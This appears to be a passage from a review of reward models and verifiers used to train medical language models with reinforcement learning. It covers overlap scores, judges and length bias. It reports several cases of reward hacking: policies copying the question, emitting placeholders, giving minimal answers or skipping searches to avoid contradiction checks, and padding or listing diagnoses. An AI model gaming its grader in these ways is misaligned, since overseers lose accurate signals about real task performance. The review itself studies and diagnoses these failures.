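The policy trained on the average scored eight points higher on exact match than the policy trained on the exact-match score itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on exact matches alone caused the policy to overfit to a small number of short references. The threshold may also have contributed. It was 70 for the exact-match score, 50 for the average and 40 for ROUGE-L. With a higher threshold, more answers fail, so more groups contain only failures and provide no training signal.

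The researchers also tried BLEU as the reward, and training collapsed. BLEU counts the word sequences an answer shares with the reference and penalises short answers. For one question, the reference was a full sentence saying that a fetus at term weighs about six times as much as the placenta, a ratio of 6:1. The policy answered "6:01", which the researchers counted as correct despite the odd format, but its BLEU score was 0.01. If concise answers always score close to zero, the policy cannot learn that some of them are right.

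*Med-U1* shows that rewarding a policy for word overlap with reference answers increases that overlap. It does not train a policy with a learned reward model, and neither doctors nor a language model judged whether the open answers were medically correct. A policy could raise its overlap scores by copying the style of the references.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues more directly compared grading by word matching with grading by a model, on a task where the policy lists several possible answers in order. The reward was 1 divided by the position of the first correct item, so a list whose first correct item came second earned 1/2. In one run, a word-matching program decided whether an item matched the reference, and in another, GPT-4.1-mini did. The two policies included a correct answer about equally often, in 61.6% and 60.9% of cases. However, the policy trained with the program averaged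 17 items per list, while the one trained with GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.5 and put the correct answer nearer the top, which a doctor would find much more useful.

Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge raised accuracy on single-answer questions from 30.4% to 43.2% but hardly changed list accuracy. A result for one prompted judge is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the policy and the data are the same.

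### Rewarding shared medical concepts

Tanna and Jindal tried to repair word matching with medical knowledge instead of replacing it with a model. Their concept reward applies an overlap formula to the identifiers from the Unified Medical Language System:

concept reward = 2 × (concepts in both texts) / (concepts in answer + concepts in reference)

If the reference has one concept and the answer has that concept plus two others, the reward is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1), or 0.5. Every concept that isn't in the reference lowers the score, even if it is relevant.

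The full reward gives this term a weight of 0.3, a prompted judge 0.6, and a measure that discourages padding and repetition 0.1. Tanna and Jindal trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, with GRPO and tested it on 500 questions. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model. Token F1 measures how many words the answer and the reference share.

| Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
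|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.070 |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| GRPO, judge without concepts | 0.667 | 0.162 |
| GRPO, concepts without judge | 0.592 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, full reward | 0.700 | 0.202 |

The full reward has the best results, but its lead in exact match is not statistically significant. Tanna and Jindal report p = 0.41 against fine-tuning and p = 0.18 against the judge without concepts, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. The increase in token F1 over fine-tuning is clearer, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.09.

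That increase may reflect shorter answers rather than better medical content. Tanna and Jindal say that an exact match requires the reference wording verbatim, but this can't mean that the whole answer must match. An answer identical to its reference has a token F1 of 1, so an exact-match rate of 0.700 would make the average token F1 at least 0.700, whereas the reported average is 0.202. The program probably checks whether the answer contains the reference. An answer that contains a two-word reference has a token F1 of 0.145 at about 26 words and 0.202 at about 18, so cutting about eight unnecessary words would produce the whole gain.

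The printed formula for the judge's reward has a problem too. The judge assigns probabilities to scores from 0 to 5, and the reward is

judge reward = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities are spread. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the scores are high. A judge that is certain an answer deserves 0 produces a reward of 1, while a judge that is evenly split between 4 and 5 produces only 0.61. Tanna and Jindal say they meant to reward distributions concentrated on high scores, so their code may differ from the formula. If it doesn't, the largest term in the reward measured the judge's confidence, and the experiment says little about judges or about how concepts complement them.

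GRPO collapsed on Qwen2.5-7B between steps 250 and 500 at every setting the researchers tried. Plain fine-tuning brought that model to an exact-match rate of 0.775, higher than any of their GRPO runs. They attribute the collapse to the way they added the KL penalty while training with a batch size of one on a single chip, but this explanation is incomplete because the smaller models trained without trouble under the same method. PPO diverged within 31 steps in all four configurations. The researchers think its value model could not assign credit to individual tokens from a single score for the whole answer.

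The experiments also included direct preference optimization, a much simpler method that trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The worse answer in each pair was a wrong exam option chosen at random. Compared with fine-tuning, this lowered exact match from 0.680 to 0.600 on Phi-3-mini and from 0.775 to 0.630 on Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model at the start, it raised exact match from 0.570 to 0.640, close to the 0.650 that GRPO reached with the full concept reward, but its token F1 was far lower, at 0.113 against 0.168.

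## Failures observed during training

Several research groups have published accounts of training runs that went wrong. Some are case reports that reproduce a few answers, and others track measurements throughout a run. One clear case is enough to show that a failure can happen, but the published cases can't show how often, because researchers have little reason to write up runs without failures.

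### A policy that repeated the question

In preliminary experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained with medical_o1_verifier_3B, a verifier released by the HuatuoGPT-o1 group, as the only reward. The policy learned to copy the question instead of answering it. One question asks for the diagnosis of a 24-year-old man with a dark patch on his chest that later grew thick hair. The reference answer is "Becker's nevus", a harmless skin lesion. The policy's entire answer was a word-for-word copy of the question, which the verifier scored 0.9844 out of 1. Another question asks which test on a corneal smear can detect rabies virus antigen. The reference answer is "Immunofluorescence test", and the copied question scored 0.9648.

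Qiu and colleagues did not test why this happened. Overlap in meaning is a more plausible cause than overlap in words. The description of the patch closely fits Becker's nevus, and a model that has learned to match texts by meaning might treat a description of a condition as equivalent to its name. Neither question shares a word with its reference, so Jaccard similarity would have given both copies 0.

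The verifier's training data may also have included few or no bare copies of the question labelled "false", if the labelled answers were all attempts to answer it. Many correct answers restate the case before naming the diagnosis, so the verifier could have learned to associate the restated details with "true". It also never receives the question, so it cannot recognise a copy.

The verifier is public, so anyone could test these explanations by scoring many copied questions twice, once against their own references and once against references from unrelated questions. If the scores fell with the unrelated references, overlap in meaning would be the more likely cause. If they stayed high, the verifier would be accepting text that looks like a question regardless of the reference.

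Qiu and colleagues print two examples of copied answers but do not report what share of answers were copies, when the copying began or how many runs it affected. A KL penalty might have limited the copying, but they don't say whether these runs omitted it, as their main runs did.

### Four ways to check medical claims

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, give a much fuller account. They used GRPO to train a policy that searches medical literature before it answers. A second model, the checker, labels each claim in the answer as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it, or neutral. The checker does not receive the reference answer, so it is not a reference-based reward model, but its labels feed into the reward in a similar way:

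reward = base reward × (1 + support score) − penalties

The support score is an average over the claims. A supported claim counts as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a contradicted one as −1.5, each multiplied by the checker's confidence. If every claim is supported with full confidence, the base reward doubles.

The base reward is meant to measure correctness, but it mostly measures length. Exact match with the reference has a weight of 58%, word overlap 25% and format 17%, and any answer of at least 80 characters gets full marks for format. An exact match is almost impossible because the test answers are 200–400 characters long and the references are more than 500. If training answers are similar to the test answers, with a typical overlap score of 0.19, word overlap contributes about 0.05 and format 0.17, so nearly four-fifths of the base reward comes from writing at least 80 characters.

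The researchers compared four checkers. The table shows the share of claims labelled as supported and the quality of the trained policy's answers, measured by BERTScore against answers written by doctors. The untrained policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 0.538.

| Checker | What splits the answer into claims | What labels the claims | Claims supported | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Sentence breaks | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model | 0% | 0.599 |
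| Classifier | Sentence breaks | PubMedBERT, fine-tuned on 11,232 clinical sentence pairs | 54.0% | 0.600 |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini | Meditron-3-8B | 75.8% | 0.565 |
| GPT | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 |

### Why one checker gave almost no signal

The likelihood checker picks the label to which Meditron assigns the highest probability, and it labelled 97% to 99% of claims neutral. The support score was therefore close to 0 for every answer, which left the base reward unchanged and gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. A fixed test would not have revealed this problem. Ji and colleagues cite 81.2% accuracy for a distilled version of the same model.

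The researchers traced the failure by changing one part at a time. The software had cut the retrieved text to 256 tokens, often leaving only a sentence or two of evidence. Raising the limit to 768 tokens increased the share of supported claims from 0% to 35.7%. Using GPT-4o-mini to split the answers into claims raised it to 37.5%, and using GPT-4o-mini to label the claims as well raised it to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

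Ji and colleagues blame the likelihood method, but by their own figures the missing evidence mattered about as much. Their figures also conflict. The hybrid checker and the second repair both combine GPT-4o-mini's claims with Meditron's labels, but the share is 75.8% for the hybrid checker and 37.5% for the second repair.

The policy trained with this nearly silent checker still wrote good answers, and GPT-4o-mini later found support for 80.1% of their claims. The researchers credit the training software, which automatically ran a check after each search and so taught the policy to finish with a properly marked answer. The policy did this 98.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a policy trained with search alone.

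This result also suggests how much scores vary between runs. In another run, the researchers kept the automatic checks but removed the checker's effect on the reward. That run should have scored about the same as runs with the likelihood checker, which labels almost everything neutral. It scored 0.576, while they scored 0.599 and 0.605. Both gaps are larger than the 0.009 between the classifier and the GPT checker.

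The paper's claim that a moderate checker trains a better policy than a strong one rests on that gap of 0.009, with one run per checker. The policy trained with the classifier scored higher than the one trained with the GPT checker only at the support score's original weight. When the researchers halved that weight, the classifier's policy scored 0.531 and the GPT checker's 0.547. When they doubled it, the scores were 0.545 and 0.584.

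### How a policy got around the strong checker

There is stronger evidence that the GPT checker encouraged shortcuts. The average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the policy replied with one 85-character sentence, which said that eating them may not cause it but that they are best avoided. The checker labelled the answer's one claim as supported. Because the support score is an average over claims, an answer with one safe claim scores as high as an answer with ten, and each additional claim risks a contradiction.

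Ji and colleagues tried to close this shortcut, and each repair was followed by another problem.

| Change to the training | What the policy then did |
|---|---|
| GPT checker, no safeguards | Wrote answers averaging 130 characters |
| Penalty for answers under 50 characters or without answer tags | Wrote 216 characters on average, but skipped the search in 98% of cases |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | Searched in 96.6% of cases, but wrote only 141 characters |
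| Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by the question's difficulty | Wrote 64.4% of its answers in Chinese |
| Instruction to answer in English | Stopped answering in Chinese |

The three shortcuts are giving short answers, skipping searches and answering in Chinese. All three probably make it less likely that the checker will find a contradiction. If the policy retrieves nothing, the checker has no evidence that could contradict its claims. The researchers suggest that the policy switched to Chinese because the checker's instructions were written for English, but they did not test this separately. After all the repairs, the policy scored 0.601, about the same as the policy trained with the much simpler classifier.

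In another run, with the GPT checker and no repairs, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers shortened at about step 60, searches fell at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. The shortcuts can therefore emerge in sequence without repairs triggering them. The classifier's run showed none of these changes.

However, the classifier did not prevent every shortcut. The policy trained with it made no searches on a separate test set of 85 questions. A high share of supported claims doesn't always lead to shortcuts. When the classifier was used to train a different policy, Qwen3-4B, it labelled 85.3% of claims as supported, nearly as many as the GPT checker had, but the answers stayed complete and properly marked. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the checker, only half of the outputs contained a properly marked answer. The outcome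 depends on the combination of policy and checker, so a checker that works well with one policy needs to be tested again with another.

### A placeholder that passed as an answer

Chen, Lin and colleagues saw a faster failure on science questions, including medical ones. In an early run on 100,000 questions, their prompted judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted the placeholder "$ANSWER" as a final answer. The policy soon produced only such placeholders, and training collapsed in less than one pass through the questions.

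The placeholder probably came from the policy's instructions, which required a last line with the word ANSWER where the answer should go. If the policy occasionally copied that line without filling it in, it would have received full reward for doing so.

The judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, but this did not help. In both printed examples, which concern biology, it quoted and approved a complete answer that the policy had never given. In one, the invented answer matched the reference almost word for word. The judge apparently copied the missing text from the reference and so compared the reference with itself.

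The team added an instruction to reject placeholders, but a later run still made the policy worse. Its score fell from 47.5 to 42.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, and from 16.3 to 9.8 on an open-ended version of the same questions. Rewards were high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across 1,000 answers. If every reward was either 0 or 1, the judge accepted about 98% of those answers.

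The listed settings for these experiments include a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, the same value Ji and colleagues used, so a small penalty did not prevent either failure. Chen, Lin and colleagues did not report results for medicine separately, and their judge was not a trained medical verifier, so their case mainly shows how quickly a policy can learn to exploit a single loophole.

### Scores that barely differ

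A reward can also fail without the policy exploiting it. In *Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3B model called ARMed to answer questions about medical images. Part of the reward came from comparing embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual words, and cosine similarity compares those of whole answers.

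Both scores were high for almost every answer. BERTScore averaged 0.986 with a spread of 0.029, and cosine similarity averaged 0.903 with a spread of 0.045. (The paper calls these spreads variances, but they are probably standard deviations, because scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.986 cannot have a variance above 0.014.) Even the untrained model got a BERTScore of 87 out of 100, though its answers to pathology questions had a word-overlap score of only about 5.

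GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a narrow range would do no harm if this were the only reward. The trouble starts when developers add several rewards together before that division, because the reward that varies most then dominates. Liu and colleagues measure each reward's share of the final signal as

contribution = weight × (spread of this reward / spread of the total) × correlation with the total

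and the contributions add up to 1. Suppose a word-overlap reward and an embedding reward have equal weights and are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.04. The word-overlap reward then supplies 98% of the signal.

The embedding reward had a weight of 0.4, but its contribution fell to about 0.2 during the run. Liu and colleagues call this reward collapse. The contribution of the format reward fell almost to zero, which is probably harmless, because a policy that always uses the right format has nothing more to learn from it.

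One remedy compares each embedding score with a moving threshold based on earlier scores and stretches the differences near that threshold. The standard deviations rose to 0.104 for BERTScore and 0.112 for cosine similarity. Stretching keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't help when an answer naming the wrong drug scores higher than a correct paraphrase.

The stretched reward alone improved results on four of six test sets, by at most about two points, and lowered them on the other two. On open questions, the tests used the same kinds of word-overlap and embedding scores as the reward, so higher results there do not show that more answers were medically correct.

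Liu and colleagues also noticed that the policy tended to repeat answers that had earned high rewards on similar questions, even when those answers were wrong for the new question. They do not report how often this happened, but it could be dangerous in medicine, where similar cases often need different diagnoses.

### A verifier before and after training

None of these medical accounts compares the same verifier before and after fine-tuning, but *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does so in mathematics. A program first compared each answer with the reference using fixed rules. It almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones, so a language model then judged every answer the program had rejected.

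The verifier was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, either unchanged or fine-tuned to verify answers. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that were correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepted. Both come from a fixed test on answers that the rules had not accepted. The last column shows how a 7B policy trained with each verifier scored on average across six mathematics tests.

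| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and the unchanged model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| Rules and the fine-tuned model | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |

The fine-tuned reward model did better on the fixed test, but the policy learned to exploit that model and gained almost nothing over rules alone. The researchers found no sign of exploitation with the unchanged reward model. Each policy score comes from the best point in its run, so the table probably understates the damage by the end of training.

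Huang and colleagues detected the exploitation by having GPT-4o grade answers during training and comparing its scores with the verifier's. GPT-4o was a reasonable standard because its labels had agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 examples (kappa = 0.93). The team also reported similar behaviour on general science questions.

Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. Su and colleagues, also testing on mathematics, found that a policy trained with RM-7B scored higher than one trained with the model RM-7B was built from.

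Huang and colleagues also tried to fool various verifiers with empty characters and garbled text. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were easy to fool. Those that return a verdict directly were much more robust, and a policy trained with one of them showed no reward hacking. But the medical 3B verifier also returns its verdict directly, and it accepted copied questions as answers, so developers can't rely on that design alone.

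### Warning signs

The studies noticed their failures in different ways, and some of the signs cost much less to monitor than others.

| Study | Warning sign | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | High-scoring answers that contain no answer | Someone to read them |
| Ji and colleagues | Nearly all claims with one label; changes in length, searches or language | Training logs |
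| Chen, Lin and colleagues | High rewards with little spread, and falling test scores | Training logs and a separate test |
| Liu and colleagues | A reward whose contribution falls well below its weight | Training logs |
| Huang and colleagues | A gap between the verifier's scores and another grader's | A second, reliable grader |

Training logs are easy to check, but the signs in them are ambiguous. A high reward with little spread can mean that the policy has found a loophole or that it now answers nearly every question correctly. A length monitor would have caught the short answers under the GPT checker, but it could easily have missed the copied questions, which are as long as many real answers. The theory of verifier errors shows that logs alone cannot be used to determine whether accepted answers are correct.

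A reader with no medical knowledge could have spotted the copied questions, the placeholders and the switch to Chinese by regularly checking a few of the highest-scoring answers. A policy that had learned to name a plausible but wrong drug would be much harder to catch, because only a reader with medical knowledge would notice the error. Such failures could be more common than these published cases suggest, since none of these studies describes doctors reading answers during training.

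## Evidence that answer length affects scores

Qiu and colleagues trained the same 7B policy twice on one mixture of medical questions, using a different reward for open questions each time. Answers averaged 368 tokens with RM-7B as the reward and under seven with thresholded Jaccard similarity. GPT-4o marked more of the long answers correct, and the researchers attribute this to length bias.

Length can affect a score at four points:

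- The people or models that label the training data may favour longer or shorter answers.
- The reward model may learn that preference, or pick up one of its own.
- The reward may make long answers profitable for the policy even if the scorer ignores length, for instance because a long answer has room for several guesses.
- The model that grades the finished policy may favour a certain length.

A longer answer can also be a better one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length on scores from the effect of the added content.

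### Length in the labels

Xu and colleagues at Alibaba found that annotators tended to favour short answers when judging correctness and long ones when judging completeness. The paper gives no figures for either preference.

Annotators can reasonably prefer either shorter or longer answers. Each additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim is independently right 95% of the time, an answer with five claims is free of errors 77% of the time, and an answer with fifteen only 46% of the time. But a complete answer has to cover more points, which takes more words. Labels can therefore correlate with length even if annotators never think about it.

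Xu and colleagues warn that a single reward model trained on both correctness and completeness labels easily learns that longer is better. The two kinds of label favour opposite lengths, so this happens if the preference for longer answers is stronger. Suppose the shorter answer wins 55% of 1,000 correctness pairs and the longer one wins 70% of 1,000 completeness pairs. The longer answer then wins 1,150 of the 2,000 pairs, or 57.5%. A reward model that predicts poorly from the medical content can therefore reduce its training loss by scoring longer answers higher.

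According to the *Supplementary Material for UltraMedical*, the experts who checked the test pairs were instructed that a longer response is not necessarily better and that they should avoid verbosity. But GPT-4 graded the training answers on a five-point scale, and the lowest grade was for responses with faults such as being incomplete or vague. A grader using that scale will often give longer answers higher grades, and those answers will often deserve them.

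Any length preference in RM-7B's training labels came from its 72B teacher.

### Length in the reward model

The most detailed recent measurements come from outside medicine. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five preference reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Four are recent and strong, and their developers had tried to remove any preference for long answers. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

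Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between answer length and score in three ways. They first calculated it over all the answers in RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models. They then collected 64 answers to each of several hundred questions and calculated it separately for each question, once with general requests and once with school mathematics.

The third measurement was a controlled comparison using mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words), and a longer version of the correct answer rewritten by a language model (477 words). The comparison measured how often each version of the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one. A reward model that ignores length should do equally well with both versions.

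| Reward model | Correlation over all answers | Within a question, general | Within a question, mathematics | Correct answer wins, concise | Correct answer wins, verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 75.2% | 67.7% |
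| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa favors longer answers. When the answers are similar in length, it does no better than chance, but when the correct answer is two to three times longer, it picks that answer 84% of the time. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Lengthening the correct answer makes them 7.5 to 25 percentage points more likely to prefer the wrong one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data.

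All four newer models have clearly positive correlations in the first column, but that column alone would be misleading because a correlation over all answers mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. If some questions get long answers and high scores, length and score will be correlated even if length doesn't affect how the reward model scores answers to the same question. Longer answers in the test set may also be better.

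GRPO compares answers to the same question, so the correlations within a question matter most for training. A correlation of 0.17 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than average gets, on average, an advantage about 0.17 higher than an answer of average length. That is small next to the +1.73 for the only correct answer in a group of four. But a length bias consistently pushes the policy toward longer answers, unlike a real mistake, whose effect depends on the question.

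The controlled comparison also has a weakness, because the verbose answers came from a model instructed to add explanation and context, which may have made them tedious or introduced new mistakes. A low score for padding is defensible, but it is harder to defend when a wrong answer scores higher as a result.

Some scores depend on length because of how they are calculated. Xu and colleagues tried scoring answers by adding the log-probabilities of their tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so nearly every extra token lowers the total. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 50-token answer scores −25 and a 200-token answer scores −100. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose a different way to combine the values.

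### A medical test with length removed

Zhang and colleagues built the "length" part of the UltraMedical test so that answer length would not help a reward model pick the better answer. Each pair has one answer from Llama 3 70B and one of the same length from Llama 3 8B, and GPT-4 had scored the larger model's answer much higher. After the expert check, 180 pairs remained.

A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right about half the time on these pairs. The UltraMedical reward model and the four general ones all did clearly better, so they must respond to something besides length.

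The UltraMedical model's lead of 12 pairs over the best general model is small enough to be chance. It may also come from the model's training data, which includes answers from both Llama models. The reward model was therefore trained on many pairs in which Llama 70B beat Llama 8B, and it could do well just by recognising the larger model's style.

The test also can't show how much length affects a reward model's scores when the two answers differ in length. Measuring that would require some pairs in which the better answer is longer and others in which it is shorter. If a model did much better on the first kind than on the second, the gap would measure its bias. Fein and colleagues' mathematics experiment comes close to this, but UltraMedical has no medical equivalent.

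### Why a policy gains from naming more diagnoses

A scorer can encourage long answers without rewarding length itself. The containment rule, for example, accepts any answer that includes the reference. Suppose a policy must diagnose many patients with breathlessness, and for each the right diagnosis is heart failure with probability 0.5, pneumonia with probability 0.2 and a blood clot in the lung with probability 0.1.

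| Diagnoses named | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 50% |
| Heart failure, pneumonia | 70% |
| Heart failure, pneumonia, blood clot | 80% |

The policy receives 60% more reward when it names three diagnoses instead of one, although its medical knowledge has not improved. Adding a fourth diagnosis with a probability of 0.05 would raise the pass rate to 85%. As long as extra diagnoses are not penalized, the reward always favors adding another.

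GRPO reliably favours the longer answer because it never scores lower than the shorter one. Suppose half of the answers in each group name only heart failure and half name all three diagnoses. If heart failure is correct, every answer passes, and if none of the three is correct, every answer fails. The policy learns nothing about length in either case. In the remaining 30% of cases, only the lists pass, so each list gets an advantage of +1 and each single diagnosis gets −1.

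This matches a result from Taveekitworachai and colleagues, whose policy began to put several answers in the space for one when trained with a similar rule. Using a language model as the scorer does not necessarily close this loophole. The verification prompt in *CURE-Med* tells GPT-4o to judge only whether the response is correct with respect to the reference. It has no rule on length or on naming several diagnoses, so GPT-4o could either accept or reject a list that contains the right answer.

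RM-7B's instructions are stricter, but it is designed to receive only the last line, so the policy incurs no penalty for any text before that. The earlier text may even help if working through the case leads to a better diagnosis. A policy trained this way could write longer and longer answers even if RM-7B doesn't score long answers higher.

### Why Jaccard similarity rewards short answers

Jaccard similarity instead penalizes extra words. If the reference is a two-word diagnosis, a policy that gives only the diagnosis scores 1, but one that gives it in a sentence of 20 distinct words scores 2/20, or 0.1.

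The threshold of 0.6 that Qiu and colleagues used makes this pressure much harsher. If an answer contains all n distinct words of the reference and e others, it passes only when

n / (n + e) ≥ 0.6

which means that e can be at most two-thirds of n. With a two-word reference, the answer can have one extra word. With a five-word reference, it can have three. The correct diagnosis in a normal sentence usually earns nothing.

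A policy trained on this reward has to match the reference answer almost word for word, and it loses the reward if it includes reasoning in its answer. An average length of 6.64 tokens is about what one would expect from the formula. Because the reward makes these answers short, they are a poor baseline for judging whether other answers are too long.

### When the final grader favours long answers

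Graders can favour long answers too. In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues trained a 3B policy on general questions and writing tasks with several rewards, including ones from GRM-Llama-3B, a preference reward model, and PrefBERT, a small reference-based model trained to predict quality ratings. GPT-4 and human experts then rated the results from 1 to 5.

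| Reward | Words per answer | GPT-4's rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 195 | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 183 | 3.11 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 181 | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| PrefBERT | 258 | 3.31 | 3.36 |
| GRM-Llama-3B | 711 | 3.41 | 2.55 |

GRM-Llama-3B gave higher scores to longer answers, and the policy trained with it learned to write more than three times as much as before. Experts rated this policy lowest of the five, but GPT-4 rated it highest, even though GPT-4's instructions listed conciseness among the criteria. For a prompt that asked for a response in 66 words, GRM-Llama-3B gave 0.37 to a 688-word response and 0.22 to a 58-word one, while the human ratings were 1 and 4, respectively.

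This is the clearest case here of a length bias passing from a reward model to a policy without the final grader detecting it. But the experts were not reacting to length alone, because many of the long answers were cut off at the 1,024-token limit and some contained Chinese characters. The paper is also an unfinished draft. It describes 150 rated prompts per dataset but reports some percentages, such as 47.5%, that are impossible with 150 ratings.

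Answers from the policy trained with PrefBERT grew only about a third longer, and the experts rated that policy highest of the five. The reference answer may have limited this growth, but Liang and colleagues can't show this because PrefBERT and GRM-Llama-3B also differ in size and training data.

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts marked open answers from four models, and their agreement with a prompted judge had a kappa of 0.649. The judge relied more on surface overlap with the reference and often missed errors of context or errors outside the main point. The paper doesn't report how this varied with answer length, but a long answer has more room for the reference's wording and for mistakes that such a judge would miss.

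### Testing the main medical result

Qiu and colleagues tested five versions of their 7B policy on 1,000 held-out questions from the HuatuoGPT-o1 collection. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was correct.

| Training data | Reward for open questions | Marked correct | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.4% | 70.20 |
| Multiple-choice | – | 54.0% | 50.25 |
| Open | Thresholded Jaccard | 50.1% | 6.64 |
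| Mixture | Thresholded Jaccard | 54.4% | 6.64 |
| Mixture | RM-7B | 60.1% | 368.24 |

RM-7B leads thresholded Jaccard by 5.7 points on the same mixture. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.3 points with 1,000 questions, so the difference in GPT-4o's marks is probably real. (The identical averages of 6.64 tokens for two separately trained policies are suspicious, and one of them may be a copying error. The threshold would keep both policies brief in any case.)

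Qiu and colleagues discount the result for two reasons. Citing earlier research on language models as judges, they argue that GPT-4o favours verbose answers regardless of quality. They also take the policy's verbosity as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the policy learned to exploit evaluation biases instead of improving its answers.

The policy trained on RM-7B's verdicts, not GPT-4o's, so it could have learned to exploit a bias in GPT-4o only if RM-7B has the same bias. RM-7B may share it, because the two models agree closely on other answers, with a kappa of 0.91 in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. But Qiu and colleagues did not test whether RM-7B gives higher scores to longer answers, and they don't say whether it received the whole answer or only the last line. If it received only the last line, padding earlier in the answer could not have raised the reward directly.

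The table gives little support to the idea that GPT-4o simply rewards longer answers. The policy trained only on multiple-choice questions wrote answers more than seven times as long as those of the mixture policy trained with Jaccard, yet the two scored 54.0% and 54.4%. The untrained policy wrote longer answers than either and scored lower. The policies differ in training as well as answer length, so the comparison can't rule out a length bias. But any such bias would have to be weak below 70 tokens and much stronger at 368.

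If both mixture policies were really right 54.4% of the time and GPT-4o marked the short answers without error, length bias would have to have made it accept about 57 of the 456 wrong long answers, or one in eight. GPT-4o was 94.5% accurate in Chen and colleagues' hand check of HuatuoGPT-o1's rewards. That accuracy would allow for so many false positives only if nearly all of GPT-4o's errors were of this kind. A bias of this size is therefore possible, but the hand check gives no particular reason to expect it.

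The two mixture policies scored almost the same on the multiple-choice tests, which gives the researchers' view some indirect support. However, those tests don't measure how well a policy produces a diagnosis when it has no options to choose from.

The long answers may also be more accurate. With about 368 tokens, a policy can go through the findings and rule out alternatives before giving a diagnosis, while a policy limited to seven tokens has to name one immediately. If this reasoning helps, RM-7B's policy would give more correct diagnoses without knowing more medicine. Longer answers can also help the grader by giving a synonym or explaining a term that does not match the reference. Qiu and colleagues include none of these long answers, so readers can't tell whether they contain reasoning, padding or lists of diagnoses.

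Some of the additional text may be valuable to patients. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model, argues that medical responses need enough detail to be professional, and the model's training rewards brevity only once the quality is adequate. Each HuatuoGPT-o1 question has one short reference answer, so the test cannot measure that benefit.

Several inexpensive checks could distinguish between these explanations:

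- **Shorten the long answers.** Someone could cut each one down to its final diagnosis and have GPT-4o mark it again. If the score stayed near 60%, the diagnoses themselves would be better. If it fell to about 54%, the extra text would have earned the difference.
- **Lengthen the short answers.** Adding neutral medical text to the seven-token answers, without changing the diagnosis, would show whether GPT-4o raises its marks for length alone.
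- **Run the same pairs through RM-7B.** This would show whether the reward model has a length preference for the policy to exploit.

None of these checks would show whether GPT-4o is right about the diagnoses. Doctors would have to grade the answers from both policies to test that, without knowing which policy produced each one. At one minute per answer, grading all 2,000 would take about 33 hours.

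## Methods for correcting length bias

Developers can correct length bias in the training labels, in the reward model or while the policy trains. Xu and colleagues worked with medical answers, but the other corrections described here come from research on general chat and mathematics and mostly target preference reward models.

### Balancing the training pairs

Xu and colleagues balance the data before training the reward model. They group training pairs by length and sample from the groups so that length no longer predicts which answer is better. The table shows one way to do this, with 1,000 invented pairs.

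| Better answer compared with the worse one | Pairs collected | Pairs sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 words longer | 400 | 100 |
| Up to 100 words longer | 300 | 200 |
| Up to 100 words shorter | 200 | 200 |
| Over 100 words shorter | 100 | 100 |

A rule that always picks the longer answer is right on 700 of the 1,000 collected pairs (70%), but on only 300 of the 600 sampled pairs, which is no better than chance.

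Developers have to group the pairs by how much the lengths differ as well as by which answer is longer. Suppose they instead drew 300 pairs at random from the 700 in which the longer answer is better, and kept all 300 of the others. A reward model could then be right on about 62% of pairs by scoring the longer answer higher when the gap exceeds 100 words and the shorter one higher otherwise.

Sampling discards 400 labelled pairs in this example, which is expensive if doctors supplied the labels. Weighting would keep every pair, counting each one in the first group as 0.25 and each one in the second as 0.67.

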